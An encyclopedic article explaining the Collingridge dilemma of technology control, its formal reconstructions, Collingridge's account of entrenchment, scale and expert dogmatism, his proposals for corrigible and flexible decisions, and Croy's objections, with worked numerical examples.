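# The Collingridge dilemma and its use in AI safety and governance

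## What is the Collingridge dilemma?

The Collingridge dilemma is the claim that people can easily change a technology while it is new but know too little about its effects to justify a change, and that by the time they know enough, change has become slow and expensive. David Collingridge, a British researcher on technology policy, set out the idea in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) and called it the "dilemma of control".

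The idea belongs to science and technology studies (STS), the study of how science, technology and society shape one another. It poses the greatest problem for technology assessment, the organised study of a technology's likely effects to inform decisions about it. Assessors have little evidence while they can still influence a design, and by the time they have more, the design may be fixed. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, count the dilemma among the best-established challenges to technology assessment. More recently, the idea has spread among people working on AI safety (the effort to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence systems) and AI governance (work on the rules and institutions that steer AI).

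### Collingridge and his book

Collingridge lived from 1945 to 2005, according to the Wellcome Collection's *David Collingridge* page. He worked at the University of Aston in Birmingham, in the Technology Policy Unit, an interdisciplinary postgraduate unit founded by the physicist Ernest Braun in 1973. He and Braun published *Technology and Survival* together in 1977. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) dates his active research from the late 1970s to the early 1990s. After the 1980 book he wrote *Critical Decision Making* (1982) and *Technology in the Policy Process* (1983), a study of nuclear power. *Science Speaks to Power* (1986), written with Colin Reeve, covers the role of experts in policymaking, and *The Management of Scale* (1992) covers the large mistakes of large organisations.

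In the preface to *The Social Control of Technology*, Collingridge counted the question "can we control our technology" among the most pressing of his time. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, he drew mainly on the experience of the 1960s and 1970s with nuclear power and with air and water pollution, and on a longer history of the motor car. Genus and Stirling interpret "social control" politically, as the scope for people usually excluded from decisions about technology to influence its direction, against the pull of established interests.

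Collingridge argues that avoiding a technology's harmful effects requires somebody to know that it has, or will have, those effects, and somebody to be able to change it so as to avoid them. These two conditions seldom hold at the same time. Early on, people can still control the technology, but they cannot know enough about the social harm it will do to justify controlling it. Collingridge writes that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (p. 19 of his book, quoted by the philosopher Marvin Croy (1996) in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*).

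### The car in 1908

Collingridge illustrates the dilemma with the motor car in 1908, when Ford brought out the Model T. In Croy's summary, people could then have easily changed the car's design and how drivers used it, but they could not have predicted the air pollution, lead in petrol, drain on non-renewable resources or changes in social life that followed. These effects are now well known, and some are grave. The European Environment Agency, for example, reports that no level of lead appears to be harmless to a child's developing brain. But so much else has come to depend on the car that changing it is very hard.

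Collingridge called the situation of 1908 the "prediction horn" of the dilemma and the later one the "control horn". Other writers use different names. For instance, *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2025) calls the early one the "knowledge problem" and the late one the "power problem".

The example may understate what people in 1908 could foresee. The historian Flink notes in *Car Culture* that by 1903 the belief that the car would soon replace the horse was already commonplace. So people foresaw the car's spread but had no good idea of its effects. This fits a more careful sentence of Collingridge's, quoted by Liebert and Schmidt, which says that nobody can foresee a technology's development "in any detail".

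People at the time also knew first-hand that cars raised dust. According to Hansard, a speaker in the House of Lords on 29 July 1908 described the misery of cottagers beside the roads on dry Sundays. He cited a Royal Commission that had found three ways to reduce the nuisance: change the structure of the car, treat the roads, or regulate speed. Some effects of a new technology are therefore obvious immediately. Dust was one of them because a single car raises a cloud of it, whereas city smog takes a great many cars.

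The example also makes early change sound a little easier than it was. One day before the Lords debate, a member of the Commons asked John Burns, the minister responsible, for a rule on the minimum height of car bodies, hoping it would reduce the dust. According to Hansard, Burns promised to take note of the idea but was "not sanguine" that he could adopt it. He gave no reason, and he may have doubted that the rule would work. Still, he did not agree to a modest change to a young technology, even though motorists themselves admitted the harm it was meant to reduce.

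### The dilemma as a formal argument

Collingridge constantly referred to this difficulty as a dilemma, but Croy points out that he never wrote it in the form that logicians give that name. In a constructive dilemma, the first premise offers two alternatives, two further premises attach a consequence to each, and the conclusion is that one consequence or the other must follow. Croy rebuilt the argument in this form twice. One version concerns the stage that a technology has reached:

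1. A technology is either at an early stage, when nobody knows what to change, or at a late stage, when change is expensive, difficult and slow.
2. If it is at an early stage, control is not possible.
3. If it is at a late stage, control is not feasible.
4. So control is either not possible or not feasible.

The other concerns the strategy of the person who wants control:

1. Anyone who tries to control a technology either predicts its consequences early or reacts to them as they unfold.
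2. Early prediction fails, because predictions at that point are unreliable.
3. Reaction fails, because by then the technology has become rigid.
4. So the attempt fails, through unreliable prediction or through rigidity.

The stage and strategy versions are different arguments, although Croy presents the strategy version as a way of making the alternatives explicit. In the stage version, time moves a technology from one stage to the next without anyone choosing, and the conclusion describes the predicament of whoever is in charge. In the strategy version, someone faces two courses of action, both bad, so only this version is a dilemma in the ordinary sense. The conclusions also differ in strength, since "not feasible" allows that a government willing to pay a great deal might succeed, while "fails" does not.

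Neither version quite matches what Collingridge wrote. The second premise of the stage version, that early control is impossible, seems to directly contradict his remark that the early stage is exactly when people can control a technology. The two agree only if "control" in the premise means avoiding harm, which by his own two conditions requires knowledge as well as the power to change things. In the strategy version, reaction fails outright, whereas Collingridge said that late control is costly and slow. He was also describing a tendency when he called control difficult and "not rarely impossible", while a deductive argument about every technology allows no exceptions.

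The formal versions are still useful. Both are valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise, and the main responses to the dilemma differ in which premise they reject. Some theorists reject the claim that early prediction fails. Bayesian decision theorists, for instance, assign probabilities to the possible outcomes, revise them as evidence comes in and choose the option with the best expected result. Collingridge thought this hopeless for new technologies, because decisions about them are made under ignorance, meaning that the people deciding cannot even list all the possible outcomes, let alone assign probabilities to them. He instead rejected the claim that reaction fails, and argued for choices that people can correct quickly and cheaply when they turn out badly.

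Croy disputes the opening premise. He argues that few technologies are either wholly unpredictable or understood too late, and that most lie somewhere between, where people can make reliable predictions "by degrees". He thinks the useful work is to find out how far those predictions reach. This is a strong reply to the stage version, which depends on a sharp line between early and late. It is weaker against the strategy version, since a partly reliable prediction may still miss the one effect that matters.

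### What Collingridge did not claim

The dilemma does not establish when to act. Liebert and Schmidt remark that Collingridge was not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean, and Croy makes the same complaint, asking whether the electric car was a new technology in 1990. Croy grants that nobody could predict everything that would follow from its adoption, but notes that people could forecast its consequences far better than those of the car in 1908. Without a test for newness, nobody can tell from the dilemma whether a technology is still in its early stage, or how long that stage will last. Anyone who cites the dilemma in support of either early regulation or waiting is therefore adding a judgement of their own. In the case of early regulation, this might be that a mistaken early rule does less harm than a late one.

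Collingridge also did not claim that control is always impossible, though the best-known wording leaves out his qualifications. That wording is a maxim from the preface, reproduced in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), which says without qualification that when change is easy, nobody can foresee the need for it, and when the need is apparent, change has become expensive, difficult and time-consuming. *Speculating About Robot Moral Standing* quotes a milder sentence from the preface, which says that when people discover a technology's bad effects, it is "often" so much a part of economic and social life that controlling it is "extremely difficult". Page 19 uses the harsher phrase "not rarely impossible", but even that does not mean "always". According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, historical experience clearly refutes the most extreme reading,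 on which adequate control can never succeed. That reading would also have left Collingridge little reason to write the rest of the book.

Collingridge states the dilemma on page 19 of a 200-page book. Genus and Stirling refer to several of the later chapters. Chapter 3 covers entrenchment, the process by which other technologies, firms and habits come to depend on a technology, so that changing it means changing them too. Other chapters cover forecasts that help to bring about the demand they predict, and the dogmatism of experts. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* describes him as a critic of the dilemma because he went on to explain how people can keep a technology controllable.

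*The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026), a paper on why ethical problems in technology go unaddressed, objects that the dilemma identifies a timing problem without explaining the mechanisms of knowledge that produce it. This is a fair criticism of the one-sentence summary of the dilemma but much less fair to Collingridge's book as a whole, although the book does explain more about why technologies become hard to change than about why their effects are so hard to foresee.

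### The pacing problem

The Collingridge dilemma differs from the pacing problem, which is the tendency of law to change more slowly than the technology it governs, though people often confuse the two. They overlap, since a slow legislature gives a technology more time to become entrenched, but they have different causes. A parliament that could pass any law within a day would have no pacing problem. It would still face the prediction horn, because in a technology's first years it would not know which law to pass. It would also face much of the control horn, because passing a law quickly does not rebuild factories, roads or towns.

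The pacing problem can also arise when a technology's effects are easy to predict. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes pollutants that scientists understood well, because new fuel-burning machines give off the same kinds of emissions as old ones. Regulators still lagged, mostly because of arguments over whether controls were necessary, feasible or worth the cost, and millions of polluting cars were on the road before anyone began to reduce their emissions.

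## Why did Collingridge think technologies become hard to change?

Most obstacles to changing an established technology lie outside parliament, and Collingridge spent much of *The Social Control of Technology* on them. The main ones are entrenchment, the hedging circle, long lead times, large scale, competition and the dogmatism of experts.

Collingridge used the term "control cost" for what it costs to apply a remedy to a decision that proved mistaken. A city that buys too many buses can sell some of them, so its control cost is low, but a city that digs a railway tunnel in the wrong place cannot move it. The delay before a remedy takes effect also matters, because people have to live with the harm until then. Each of the obstacles raises the control cost, lengthens this delay or stops people from noticing the mistake.

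### Entrenchment

Collingridge published an article on entrenchment in 1979, a year before the book. Entrenchment builds up as people make many small adaptations to a technology, each of which makes sense by itself. A carmaker in 1908 could have altered an engine without consulting anyone. Fifty years later, the engine itself was no harder to redesign, but a carmaker that wanted to abandon petrol would have needed a new network of filling stations, and many of its customers had bought houses too far from work to walk.

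The lead that oil companies added to petrol from the 1920s is a smaller example. Lead prevents fuel from igniting at the wrong moment in the cylinder, which allowed engineers to design more powerful engines with higher compression. Those engines ran badly on ordinary unleaded fuel, and refiners had little reason to invest in other ways of making suitable petrol. Removing the lead therefore meant changing both refineries and engines.

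In *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, Liebert and Schmidt compare an entrenched technology to a train on a track, and call this a kind of technological determinism (the view that technology follows its own course and society has to adjust). The comparison suits entrenchment, which can build up without anyone intending it, but it suits Collingridge's other causes much less well, because they involve people choosing an inflexible option when they had alternatives.

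### The hedging circle

To hedge is to protect oneself against being wrong. Collingridge thought that energy planners did this in a way that made their own forecasts come true, and he called the process the "hedging circle". For electricity, it works like this:

1. Planners have to decide now how much electricity the country will need in about ten years, because large power stations take that long to build.
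2. They cannot know what demand will be, so they compare the two mistakes they could make. If they build too much, bills rise a little. If they build too little, there are blackouts, and the public blames the planners.
3. They therefore choose a generous forecast, just in case, and order more large stations of the kind they already have.
4. The stations open, and there is electricity to spare. Consumers adjust to the new supply, for example by installing electric heating.
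5. Demand rises towards the forecast. The planners conclude that they were right to expect growth, and they make the next forecast in the same way.

Suppose peak demand is 40 gigawatts and planners expect it to reach between 45 and 60. They build for 60. With electricity plentiful and the industry keen to sell it, demand reaches 57, and anyone who argued for 48 appears to have been badly wrong. But if the planners had built for 48, consumers might have insulated their houses or bought gas heaters, and 48 might have been enough. The planners never find out, because they only observe the demand that followed their decision.

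Genus and Stirling explain that the circle depends on a "low variety" supply system, one that relies on very few technologies. If planners could make up a shortage within a year, with small generators or better insulation, they would have no strong reason to overestimate demand. With only large stations, they cannot do this, so a low forecast looks reckless to them. Building more large stations then seems cautious, while small local generators and energy efficiency seem risky. Genus and Stirling call this reasoning a fallacy and cite the *Global Energy Assessment* (2012) as a sign that later experience has exposed it.

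Consumers do not always use the extra electricity. If they don't, the country is left with idle power stations, and critics can point out that the forecast was too high. But the planners can reply that the lights stayed on and that the spare capacity was a necessary precaution. Since they can also treat rising demand as confirmation of their forecast, the mistake is very hard to demonstrate. This would have troubled Collingridge in particular, because he took from the philosopher Karl Popper the idea that people make progress by finding their errors.

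### Lead times and scale

A technology's lead time is the time between deciding to build it and having it work. Long lead times keep the hedging circle going, and they can also cause a design fault to be repeated. If a power station takes ten years to build and a country orders one every year, it will have ordered ten before the first one runs, and any fault in the design may be present in all ten.

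In *The Management of Scale* (1992) and earlier work, Collingridge used four indicators of scale: long lead time, large unit size, capital intensity and dependence on specialised infrastructure. According to Genus and Stirling, he applied them to case studies including nuclear power, prefabricated high-rise housing, large irrigation schemes in developing countries and the US space shuttle.

Unit size is the smallest amount of a technology that anyone can build or replace. A council that dislikes a street of houses can rebuild them one at a time, but it cannot replace the fifth floor of a tower block. A technology with large units also has few of them, so one failure can stop everything. The United States had four working space shuttles when *Challenger* broke up in January 1986, and it did not fly another until September 1988.

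Capital intensity is the share of a technology's total cost that goes on building it rather than running it. The owner of an unwanted gas plant can switch it off and save most of the money, because most of the cost of gas-fired electricity is fuel. Most of the cost of nuclear electricity is construction, which the owner of an unwanted reactor has already spent. This makes mistakes expensive and discourages people from correcting them, because a station that is already paid for usually looks cheap to keep running. British nuclear power became so uneconomic that even its existing stations no longer looked cheap to run. The economist Kay writes in *Britain's 'great leap forward' was start of nuclear power failure* that its finances were hopeless even with the capital costs written down to almost zero. New gas-burning plants had made electricity cheaper, and British Energy, which ran the nuclear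 stations, collapsed in 2002.

Specialised infrastructure is whatever a technology needs that has little other use. For example, most nuclear reactors need plants that enrich uranium, and an irrigation scheme needs a dam, main canals and field channels before it can water any crops. A government that abandons the reactors or the scheme also loses the value of this infrastructure. Specialised infrastructure resembles entrenchment, except that the builders know from the beginning that they will need it.

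Nuclear power scores badly on all four indicators. Collingridge studied its history in Britain, the United States and France for his 1983 book and concluded that errors in introducing it were very costly and difficult to correct. He thought the breeder reactor, which produces more nuclear fuel than it uses, was even less flexible. Other critics of nuclear power, including the American energy analyst Amory Lovins, had already made similar points.

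Collingridge accepted that large plants may save money once a technology is working as intended, but argued that building at large scale wastes a lot of money and time if the decision turns out to be wrong. A comparison of large and small plants that assumes everything goes well therefore leaves out the main disadvantage of the large ones. His cases support this claim, but they don't show how often large projects are mistakes, because he was writing about large organisations that had gone wrong. Many large bridges and water systems have served people well for a century.

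Some technologies are also large for good technical reasons. According to *Momentum*, an account of how large technical systems grow, electricity companies become more efficient by serving a wide area where customers need power at different times. If factories use most of their power in the daytime and households in the evening, one large system can serve both with fewer power stations than two separate systems would need. But the same account also describes how an organisation's early technical choices shape its culture, so that its staff stop exploring alternatives. A company that first chose a large system for good engineering reasons may therefore keep it out of habit.

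Governments may also have wanted the features that Collingridge criticised. A technology that needs huge sums of money, central planning and a permanent staff of specialists suits both the specialists and a state that wants to control its energy supply. If so, pointing out that nuclear power was inflexible would not have persuaded many of the people who chose it.

### Competition

Collingridge blamed competition for making technologies hard to change because competitors often share the same picture of the future. They then put their effort into improving the same technology and stop looking for alternatives, whereas economists usually expect rivals to try out different ideas. Genus and Stirling add that this kind of competition also weakens influential people's critical ability, and that the competitors may be firms, nation-states or regional blocs. The pressure is hard to resist because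 a firm that stops to examine another option will probably lose ground to firms that do not.

The history of the car suggests that competition narrows the options late rather than early. At the end of the nineteenth century, three main types of engine were competing to power cars, according to *'Technological Lock-in' and the Power Source for the Motor Car*. This competition gave buyers more choice. After petrol engines won, most carmakers competed by building better petrol engines. Competition between states might narrow the options sooner, since a government that fears falling behind may copy a rival's programme before anyone has shown that it works.

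### The dogmatism of experts

Collingridge used "dogmatism" to mean the ways people with a stake in an established technology avoid criticism of it. He thought it flourished where nobody examined the technology openly, or where the examiners were too lenient or not independent. He saw scientific experts as central to the problem, and in *The Management of Scale* he described them as too optimistic, too narrowly technical, and inclined to serve the large organisations and governments that commission their work.

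Collingridge expected experts to disagree and saw "nothing wrong" with their being advocates for a policy. He worried about administrative arrangements that hide the disagreement. Genus and Stirling list three: some interests can pay for far more expertise than others, secrecy rules protect important facts from criticism, and a few experts may dominate a whole field of research.

They call the last of these the "Kehoe problem", after Robert Kehoe, an American physician who was the leading scientific authority on environmental lead in the 1930s and advised the company that sold the lead additive for petrol. His findings came to determine the accepted limit for safe exposure to lead, which was wrong. This can happen without anyone lying. If one person produces most of the evidence, officials rely on it and other scientists cite it, more and more people accept the limit without anybody checking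 it independently. Officials then see an apparent consensus that rests on one person's work.

Other scientists had warned about lead before Kehoe became the authority on it. Yandell Henderson, a professor of physiology at Yale, told a conference that lead was as serious a threat to public health as infectious disease, and predicted that conditions would worsen so gradually that lead poisoning would come on insidiously. The European Environment Agency's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* includes his warning in its history of the United States' choice of leaded petrol in 1925. So some of the ignorance about lead in the following decades came from how people organised and paid for research. Dogmatism therefore affects the prediction horn of the dilemma as well as the control horn, because a harm that experts overlook stays hidden for longer while the technology becomes more entrenched.

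Kay finds something similar in British nuclear power. He draws several lessons from its failure, including that large bureaucracies cannot tolerate honest feedback and that the British prefer superficial consensus to honest debate. This is one commentator's judgement, but it closely matches Collingridge's argument. Even open disagreement may not be enough. Liebert and Schmidt note that experts often talk at cross-purposes because they do not reflect on the values behind their own positions.

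### How this differs from economic lock-in

Economists have their own explanation of why people keep using a technology when a better one might exist. The best-known version is in W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Arthur imagined two technologies, A and B, and a series of buyers who arrive in random order. Some prefer A and others prefer B, but each technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it.

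Suppose the people who prefer A value it at 10 points more than B, and each earlier buyer of a technology adds one point to its value. Once B is more than ten buyers ahead, even they will choose B. (In general, they switch when B's lead exceeds *d*/*r*, where *d* is the strength of their preference and *r* is the value each earlier buyer adds.) From then on every buyer chooses B, so its lead keeps growing. The same can happen in A's favour. Sooner or later chance produces a long enough run of one kind of buyer for one technology to take over, and it may not be the better one.

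Pearson, in *Path dependence path creation roles for incumbents*, lists the four sources of increasing returns that Arthur identified. Scale spreads fixed costs over more units, and learning improves the product as people make and use it. Adaptation makes buyers more confident that the technology will last, and network effects make it more useful to each user as others adopt it.

Entrenchment is the part of Collingridge's account closest to Arthur's model of lock-in, and Genus and Stirling treat the two as related. In Arthur's model, nobody is in charge. Each buyer makes a reasonable choice, and lock-in follows from the order in which buyers happen to arrive. But most of Collingridge's other causes involve people with power over others. The hedging circle depends on planners who fear blame for a blackout more than they fear waste. Large scale often depends on governments willing to pay for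 it, and dogmatism depends on who funds the experts and who may see their evidence. Even the lead time of a power station, which is partly due to engineering, depends on somebody choosing that kind of station.

Some critics accused Collingridge of separating technology too sharply from society. He replied in 1985 that the story of technology "obviously involves its social and institutional aspects as well", and his list of causes supports him. But Genus and Stirling fairly object that he paid too little attention to the wider institutions in which people make decisions about technology, so he identified political causes without fully explaining what produces them.

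Later economists and political scientists came somewhat closer to Collingridge's view. According to Pearson, Douglass North argued in 1990 that increasing returns can lock in institutions (systems of social rules) as well as machines. Paul Pierson suggested in 2000 that increasing returns may also be common in politics, and that this can allow established firms to use undue influence to protect their interests. Foxon's *Technological and institutional 'lock-in' as a barrier to sustainable innovation* (2002) reviews work that applies lock-in to carbon-based energy systems.

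The two accounts also have different implications for blame and remedy. If Arthur's model fits the car, some minor difference around 1900 might have left us driving steam or electric cars, and no individual buyer could have done much to change the outcome. *'Technological Lock-in' and the Power Source for the Motor Car* questions whether the outcome was that open. If Collingridge is right about power stations, a fairly small number of planners, ministers and experts made the choices that proved hard to reverse, and they could have chosen differently.

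## What did Collingridge propose to do about it?

Collingridge advised people to choose technologies that they can change later, rather than asking them to make better forecasts. According to Croy, most earlier attempts to escape the dilemma had concentrated on the prediction horn, and Collingridge believed they would fail.

### Why he gave up on better prediction

Decision theorists classify decisions by how much the decider knows. Someone who bets on a roulette wheel decides under risk, because they know every possible outcome and its probability. Someone who bets on a boxing match between two strangers decides under uncertainty, because they know the possible outcomes but not their probabilities. Collingridge placed most choices about new technologies in a third class, decisions under ignorance, where the decider doesn't even know all the possible outcomes.

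Bayesian decision theory can be applied to a boxing match, where the probabilities must be estimated, as well as to a roulette wheel, where they are known. Suppose a Bayesian adviser to a government thinks a new pesticide has a 90 per cent chance of producing a £100 million gain and a 10 per cent chance of harming farm workers, causing a £300 million loss. The expected gain is (0.9 × 100) − (0.1 × 300) = £60 million, so the adviser recommends approval. If workers start to fall ill, the adviser raises the estimated probability of harm and recalculates.

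But the sum only covers the outcomes on the adviser's list. When farmers began to spray DDT in the 1940s, nobody had listed the possibility that it would thin the eggshells of birds of prey, and evidence cannot raise the probability of an outcome nobody has thought of. A Bayesian could add an entry for "something unexpected", but they would have to guess how likely it is and how bad it would be, and the recommendation might depend entirely on those guesses. In the pesticide example, a 5 per cent chance of an unexpected £2 billion loss would turn the expected gain into an expected loss.

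Collingridge drew his alternative from Popper's philosophy of science. Popper held that nobody can prove a general theory true, but that people can show it to be false, as one black swan disproves the theory that all swans are white. Knowledge therefore grows when people look for errors and correct them. In his Aston thesis, *The fallibilist theory of value and its application to decision making*, Collingridge (1979) applied this idea to decisions. He argued that because any decision may prove wrong, people should favor decisions they can easily reverse, and he developed ways to measure how reversible a decision is.

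A government cannot abandon a faulty reactor as easily as a scientist can abandon a refuted theory. Learning by trial and error also requires people to survive their errors. This is why Collingridge, unlike Popper, had to consider so carefully how difficult and expensive decisions are to correct.

He also rejected the idea that a decision is rational only if the people making it can justify it in advance. David Sanford Horner, who applied this criticism to computer ethics, gives several reasons for it. Full information exists only about the past, while decisions concern the future, and even that information may cost too much to collect. Values are difficult to justify too. If a minister defends a dam because it will create jobs, someone can ask why jobs matter more than the valley it will flood, and whatever principle the minister cites will need its own justification. Collingridge concluded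 that people should keep their values open to criticism, as well as their forecasts.

The demand for justification also puts people under strong pressure to suppress their doubts, according to Genus and Stirling. For example, a planner who has to justify a power station to get it approved has a reason to present the forecast of electricity demand as more certain than it is.

Still, Collingridge needed a reason to prefer one option over another before anyone knew how either would turn out, and this looks a lot like justifying the choice in advance. His reason was that some options are easier to correct than others. Croy's main disagreement with him is over whether that reason is enough.

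*Control in Crisis*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, describes a newer tradition that starts from similar assumptions, called "decision-making under deep uncertainty". Its practitioners work on problems such as climate change and infrastructure, and they assume that some ignorance cannot be eliminated.

### Small steps

Collingridge took his model for politics from Charles Lindblom, an American political economist who defended what he called "muddling through" in a 1959 article. Genus and Stirling identify two parts to Lindblom's approach. First, governments make fairly small changes to what already exists, although these may add up to a large change. Second, people likely to be affected take part, and by continually adjusting to one another they help prevent the worst mistakes of central planning.

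Small steps help people discover what they want, as well as what works. Curry (2011), in *can we make good decisions under ignorance*, quotes the researcher Smithson, who credits Lindblom with noticing that people may not have knowable preferences and may change their goals while making a decision. For example, a town that closes one street to cars for a summer may find that its residents care more about quiet than parking, which they could not have told a planner beforehand.

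From this, Collingridge drew the strict rule that people should avoid any decision they cannot take in small steps. He wanted it to govern the "normal machinery of politics", rather than a special procedure for new technologies. In *The Management of Scale* he added that learning by trial and error requires several interest groups to share power, "each having a veto". The people who would suffer from a mistake are likely to notice it, and a veto lets them stop it. However, a veto can also protect a mistake. With one, carmakers and oil companies could have kept lead in petrol.

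Small steps can also add up to entrenchment that is hard to reverse, even when each step was easy to reverse. A government that follows Lindblom therefore has to watch where its steps are leading. Small steps may also be too slow in an emergency, and Genus and Stirling raise climate change as a serious difficulty for Collingridge here. They suggest that many small changes can occasionally produce a transformation, but admit that the tension remains.

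Lindblom's approach has lost much of its standing among scholars. *Incrementalism*, an article on what became of it, calls it "a spent intellectual force" and cites a 1993 assessment by Collingridge himself and Edward Woodhouse. Both sympathised with the approach but acknowledged that it had not produced a lively tradition of research.

### What makes a decision easy to correct

Suppose a water company starts adding a new chemical to its supply to stop the pipes from corroding. Four quantities determine how much trouble a mistake would cause. The monitoring cost is what the company spends on checking for problems, for example by testing the water. The error cost is the harm the chemical does until somebody fixes the problem. The control cost is what the company pays to remove the chemical and use something else. The response time is the time from the start of the problem until the remedy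 works. Collingridge's criteria combine these quantities in different ways.

Corrigibility describes a decision. Collingridge called a decision highly corrigible if people can discover a mistake "quickly and cheaply", and if the mistake imposes only small costs that they can eliminate quickly and at little expense. A corrigible decision therefore needs low values for all four quantities, and one high value can spoil it. Builders could have stopped using asbestos fairly cheaply, for instance, but the diseases it causes take decades to appear, so the response time was terribly long. (In AI safety, "corrigible" has a different meaning, and describes an AI system that does not resist correction.)

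Collingridge considered a system easy to control if the people steering it can respond to an error quickly and lose little performance in the meantime. Controllability therefore depends mostly on response time and error cost. Genus and Stirling add a political side to controllability by also including how effectively, cheaply and promptly people in general can redirect a technology. A water company might be able to correct a wrong chemical dose within an hour and still ignore every resident who wants it to stop using the chemical.

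Flexibility is the range of options that remain open after a decision. It lowers the control cost and the response time, because people already have something else to use. If the water company keeps its old treatment equipment, it can switch back within a day. But flexibility doesn't help with monitoring, so a company with several alternatives may still not notice that it needs one.

A decision is insensitive to error if a wrong choice hardly matters. For Collingridge, this means that people can discover and remedy the mistake quickly, and that its costs compared with those of the correct option "make little difference to the final pay-off". Response time and error cost therefore matter most. The water company would face such a decision if it had to choose between two chemicals that work almost equally well and cost almost the same.

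Collingridge regarded making corrigible decisions, choosing controllable systems and keeping options open as three equivalent ways to think about deciding under ignorance. Genus and Stirling include insensitivity to error in a longer list of his "equivalent" strategies, along with escaping the hedging circle, managing entrenchment, reducing the dogmatism of experts and avoiding the disadvantages of large scale. The strategies overlap a great deal but are not quite the same. For example, a bridge built with twice the expected capacity is insensitive to a mistaken traffic forecast, but it is not flexible, because nobody can move it if the town grows on the other side of the valley.

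He accepted that all of this is usually expensive. He wrote that people generally have to pay for corrigibility with "high control costs", which is confusing because a corrigible decision should have a low control cost under the definition he gave a few pages earlier. He seems to have meant the whole expense of remaining able to correct mistakes, including monitoring and spare equipment, and Croy reads him this way. When people do not know the control cost in advance, Collingridge advised them to prefer options with low fixed costs, because they would lose less money by abandoning those options.

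Croy thinks monitoring may be Collingridge's most important idea. Collingridge defined it as "scrutiny of a decision's real consequences with the aim of finding error". An ordinary evaluation of a teaching program would check whether pupils learn more. Monitoring would also look for changes in how pupils treat one another, or in what teachers think their job is. Collingridge wanted monitoring to continue for as long as people could still argue about a technology, and to cover entrenched technologies as well as new ones.

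People who monitor a technology still need some idea of what to look for, which Croy says has to come from values. For computers in schools, he lists privacy, cooperation and equal opportunity, among others. This helps, but it would not have been enough with DDT, because scientists traced eggshell thinning partly by measuring old eggs that collectors had happened to keep.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An electricity company has to supply a growing region. It can build one large plant for £2.0 billion, or up to ten small units for £0.25 billion each, ordering each unit only when demand requires it. Demand will be either what the company forecast or half of that. For simplicity, the example leaves out fuel and interest.

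| | Full demand | Half demand |
|---|---|---|
| One large plant | £2.0bn | £2.0bn |
| Small units, ordered in turn | £2.5bn (ten units) | £1.25bn (five units) |

The large plant is £0.5 billion cheaper if demand arrives in full, and the small units are £0.75 billion cheaper if only half of it does. If *p* is the probability of half demand, the expected cost of the small units in billions of pounds is 2.5 × (1 − *p*) + 1.25 × *p*, or 2.5 − 1.25*p*. This is less than the large plant's cost of 2.0 if the chance of half demand exceeds 40 per cent.

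The small units do well on each of Collingridge's quantities. Monitoring costs almost nothing, because the company measures demand anyway. If demand stops growing, the company stops ordering, so the control cost is close to zero and the response time is at most the time needed to finish the unit under construction. The error cost is also lower if the design is faulty. A company that discovers this after building two small units has £0.5 billion at stake, compared with £2.0 billion for the large plant.

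These advantages depend on ordering the units one at a time. If the company ordered all ten at once, it would pay £2.5 billion whatever happened, and would be better off with the large plant.

### Croy's objection

In the example, the company pays an extra £0.5 billion for the flexibility of small units if demand arrives in full. Whether it should accept that cost depends on *p*. If the chance of half demand is 30 per cent, the small units have an expected cost of £2.125 billion and the company should build the large plant. If the chance is 50 per cent, their expected cost is £1.875 billion and it should choose them. So the company needs a forecast of demand to decide whether to pay for flexibility, but Collingridge turned to flexibility because he thought that people deciding about new technologies had no reliable forecasts.

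Croy's central objection is that nobody can spend everything on finding and correcting errors, so people have to decide how much flexibility to buy, which requires predicting its costs and benefits. He gives the example of the car in 1908, when nobody had the foresight or the equipment to monitor air pollution, so nobody could have calculated what monitoring would cost or how much harm it would prevent. Croy finds it ironic that the cost of corrigibility is hardest to measure in the early days of a technology, the period Collingridge hoped to rely on.

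Some decision rules do not use probabilities. For example, the company could work out the most it might regret under each option and choose the option with the smaller figure. This is £0.75 billion for the large plant, if demand is low, and £0.5 billion for the small units, if demand is high, so it would choose the small units. But if each small unit cost £0.3 billion, ten would cost £3.0 billion and five would cost £1.5 billion. The most the company might regret would then be £1.0 billion for the small units and only £0.5 billion for the large plant, so the rule would favour the large plant. The company can therefore manage without *p* only if it has reliable costs and a complete list of outcomes, which people deciding under ignorance do not have.

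Croy also thinks Collingridge relied too heavily on the claim that mistakes are inevitable. They may be rare or trivial, in which case expensive precautions are a waste. He thinks a less flexible approach can be equally reasonable or better when a problem is urgent, and gives the race to the moon and the search for a cure for AIDS as examples.

He also objects to the idea of keeping options open. Every decision closes some options and opens others, and the number available is always practically infinite, so nobody can maximise it. People can only try to keep the desirable options, and they need predictions to know which ones those are. This is a good argument against counting options, but it is weaker against Collingridge's practical cases, where we can see which choice leaves a company freer without counting. A company that has built two small units can still build the large plant, but one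 that has built the large plant cannot get its £2 billion back.

### Judging flexibility from the system alone

Collingridge answered objections of this kind in *Critical Decision Making* (1982). He describes a controller who steers a system through its environment by adjusting it in response to signals about how it is behaving. The benefits depend on both the system and the environment, but under ignorance the controller cannot predict how the two will interact. The controller can therefore use only knowledge of the systems themselves when choosing between two of them. He concludes that flexibility is "to be judged from the system itself".

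Much of this is right. A planner can find a plant's lead time, unit size and construction cost in its plans, and so can tell without forecasting demand that ten small units are more flexible than one large plant. If the two also cost the same at full demand, the planner should choose the small units, because they could never cost more than the large plant and might cost much less. Croy's claim that people in complete ignorance may as well choose at random seems too strong, because they may know nothing about the future and still know that they can cancel one option and not the other.

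The answer fails when flexibility costs extra, as Collingridge said it usually does. The plans show that the small units might cost £0.5 billion more, but not how likely the company is to need the flexibility they provide. Croy points out that people develop technologies to gain more than they spend, and that Collingridge never connects this aim to flexibility.

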